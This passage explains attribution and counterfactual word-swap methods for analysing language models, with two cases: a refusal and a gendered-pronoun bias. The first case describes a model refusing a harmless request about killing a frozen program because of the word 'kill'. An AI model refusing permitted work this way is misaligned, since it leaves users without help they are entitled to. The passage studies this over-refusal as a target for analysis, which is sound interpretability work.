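When a model refuses a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a frozen program, an attribution can show that "kill" made the first token of the refusal more likely. But the first token does not reliably indicate a refusal, because a reply that starts with "I" may continue with "can't help" or with "recommend".

The better test is to replace "kill" with "stop", sample perhaps 100 replies to each version, and count the refusals. A fall from 60 refusals to 2 would show that the word affects whether the model refuses, not just how it phrases the reply.

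Hanna and Ameisen suggest studying how the network arrives at a refusal by attributing from the refusal as a whole. The analyst would first find a direction in the network's internal states that corresponds to refusing, for example by subtracting the average state for accepted requests from the average for refused ones. That direction could then replace the target token. They note that little research has tried this. The analyst would also have to show that changing the state along the direction makes the model refuse more or less often.

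### A biased word

Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she". An attribution can show that the word "nurse" raises the odds of "she" relative to "he" in this sentence. That alone doesn't show a bias, because one sentence can't establish a pattern, and in a longer text an earlier mention of the nurse's name might justify the pronoun.

Swapping words provides further evidence. Amara and colleagues recommend pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, so that any change in the prediction comes from that word. An analyst could replace "nurse" with "engineer", "teacher" and other occupations in many sentences, and compare the logit difference between "she" and "he" each time. Deciding whether a consistent difference is unfair requires a separate judgement that can't be based on the scores alone.

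How often users see the biased word also depends on the decoding settings. If "she" and "he" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 produces "she" 60% of the time. At temperature 0.2 it does so 88% of the time, and greedy decoding always produces "she". The share of the logit difference attributed to "nurse" is the same in all three cases, so measuring the effect on users requires counting the words the system writes.
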